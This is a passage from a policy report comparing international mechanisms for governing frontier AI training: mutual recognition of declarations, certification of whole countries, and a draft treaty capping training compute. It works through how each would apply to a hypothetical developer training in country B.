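Under mutual recognition, as in finance, the developer would file a single declaration, and the authority that received it would share it with the others. Regulators would learn nothing about the stage in B this way while B has no declaration duty of its own. The main value of mutual recognition would therefore be as an incentive for B to adopt a duty that A and C accept, because B could then offer developers a simpler procedure.

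Governments are beginning to treat this as part of AI policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on their capacity to recognize each other's certifications, conduct joint investigations and take enforcement action against foreign AI providers.

A might recognise rules that look equivalent on paper but that B barely enforces. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. A could reduce this risk by recognising B for a limited period and only if A's inspectors could examine a sample of runs there, though these conditions would make recognition slower to negotiate.

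### Certification of whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need to license models trained with computation above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Developers would tell their national regulator about the training procedure, data and hardware before building a model. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report any customer training a frontier model.

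Both stages in the worked example far exceed that threshold, so B's regulator would learn of the agentic stage if B were certified. If B were not certified, certified countries would refuse products that involved AI from B and could stop exporting chips to it. The developer then could not sell its model in A or C if both were certified.

The import ban could affect even a model that the developer never sells, because the ban covers goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. If the developer used its private model to write software, the ban would in principle apply to the software, but customs officials would struggle to prove that the model had been used.

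One precedent is the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator does not. But a model, unlike an airline's planes, does not have to arrive somewhere inspectors can see it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) discusses institutions for trade, health and aviation, and concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing approaches.

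The import ban might survive a legal challenge. A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the United States in 1998 for applying the law unfairly and insisting that other countries use its methods. They accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States had tried to negotiate and agreed to recognise other effective methods. AI models may fall under different trade rules, and the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019. A country that objected to the ban might also retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

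Countries such as B would be tempted to stay outside and take the business that members turned away. Trager and colleagues propose requiring every member to enforce the trade restrictions as a condition of its own certification, so that no government has to decide each time whether to punish an outsider. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims, but acknowledge that the system could collapse if a few key markets left. The plan excludes AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

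Certification would be expensive for small countries, which might lack the staff to supervise developers. The organisation would offer to monitor companies on these countries' behalf.

### A treaty on training

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes much further than a duty to declare. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its fifteen articles as an example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence. The United States and China would form its first Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system in four parts:

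1. Locating chips. Within 120 days, each member moves every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It registers their location, type and quantity, updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips.
2. Reviewing training. Officials examine the code and data that members have to report before a run. They do so under supervision and may not take storage devices away. They can ask for checkpoints during the run and halt it if the model shows worrying abilities.
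3. Monitoring chips. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated calculations check what the chips are doing. If the technical body cannot tell, the owner has to switch them off.
4. Restricting outsiders. Members presume against selling chips to other countries, and could also stop renting computing to them. If a country pursues superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions or take stronger action to disrupt its work.

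The treaty would forbid both stages in the worked example. Its cap for ordinary training is 10²⁴ operations, and the pretraining is 80 times that cap and the agentic stage 60 times. If the checkpoint already existed when the treaty took effect, a lower cap of 10²³ would apply to further training, and the agentic stage would be 600 times that cap. The caps would apply whether or not the developer sells the model.

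Splitting the run across sites would not help the developer much. It would need about 4,200 sites to keep each one at 16 chips, and the treaty would still count them as one cluster because they were networked to do the same work. The treaty would also restrict research into decentralised training methods that make such splitting easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with research limits, but leaves open which research the limits should cover.

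The treaty would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would delay useful AI, give up the American lead and hurt financial markets. Trade secrets could also leak, because inspectors, including officials from the developer's main foreign rival, could remember a clever training method even if their access was supervised.

Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A more limited treaty could drop the caps but keep the chip register and the advance reports, which would in effect make it an international training declaration. It would still need strong verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that treaty inspectors need substantially different things from hardware controls than a domestic regulator does. A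 domestic regulator can usually assume that its own government is not helping a company hide chips.

B could also refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. They believe intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, so a cluster of 67,000 in B would be hard to hide.

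That advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this also held for agentic training, the stage in B would need only about 830 H100s after four years. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site that small.
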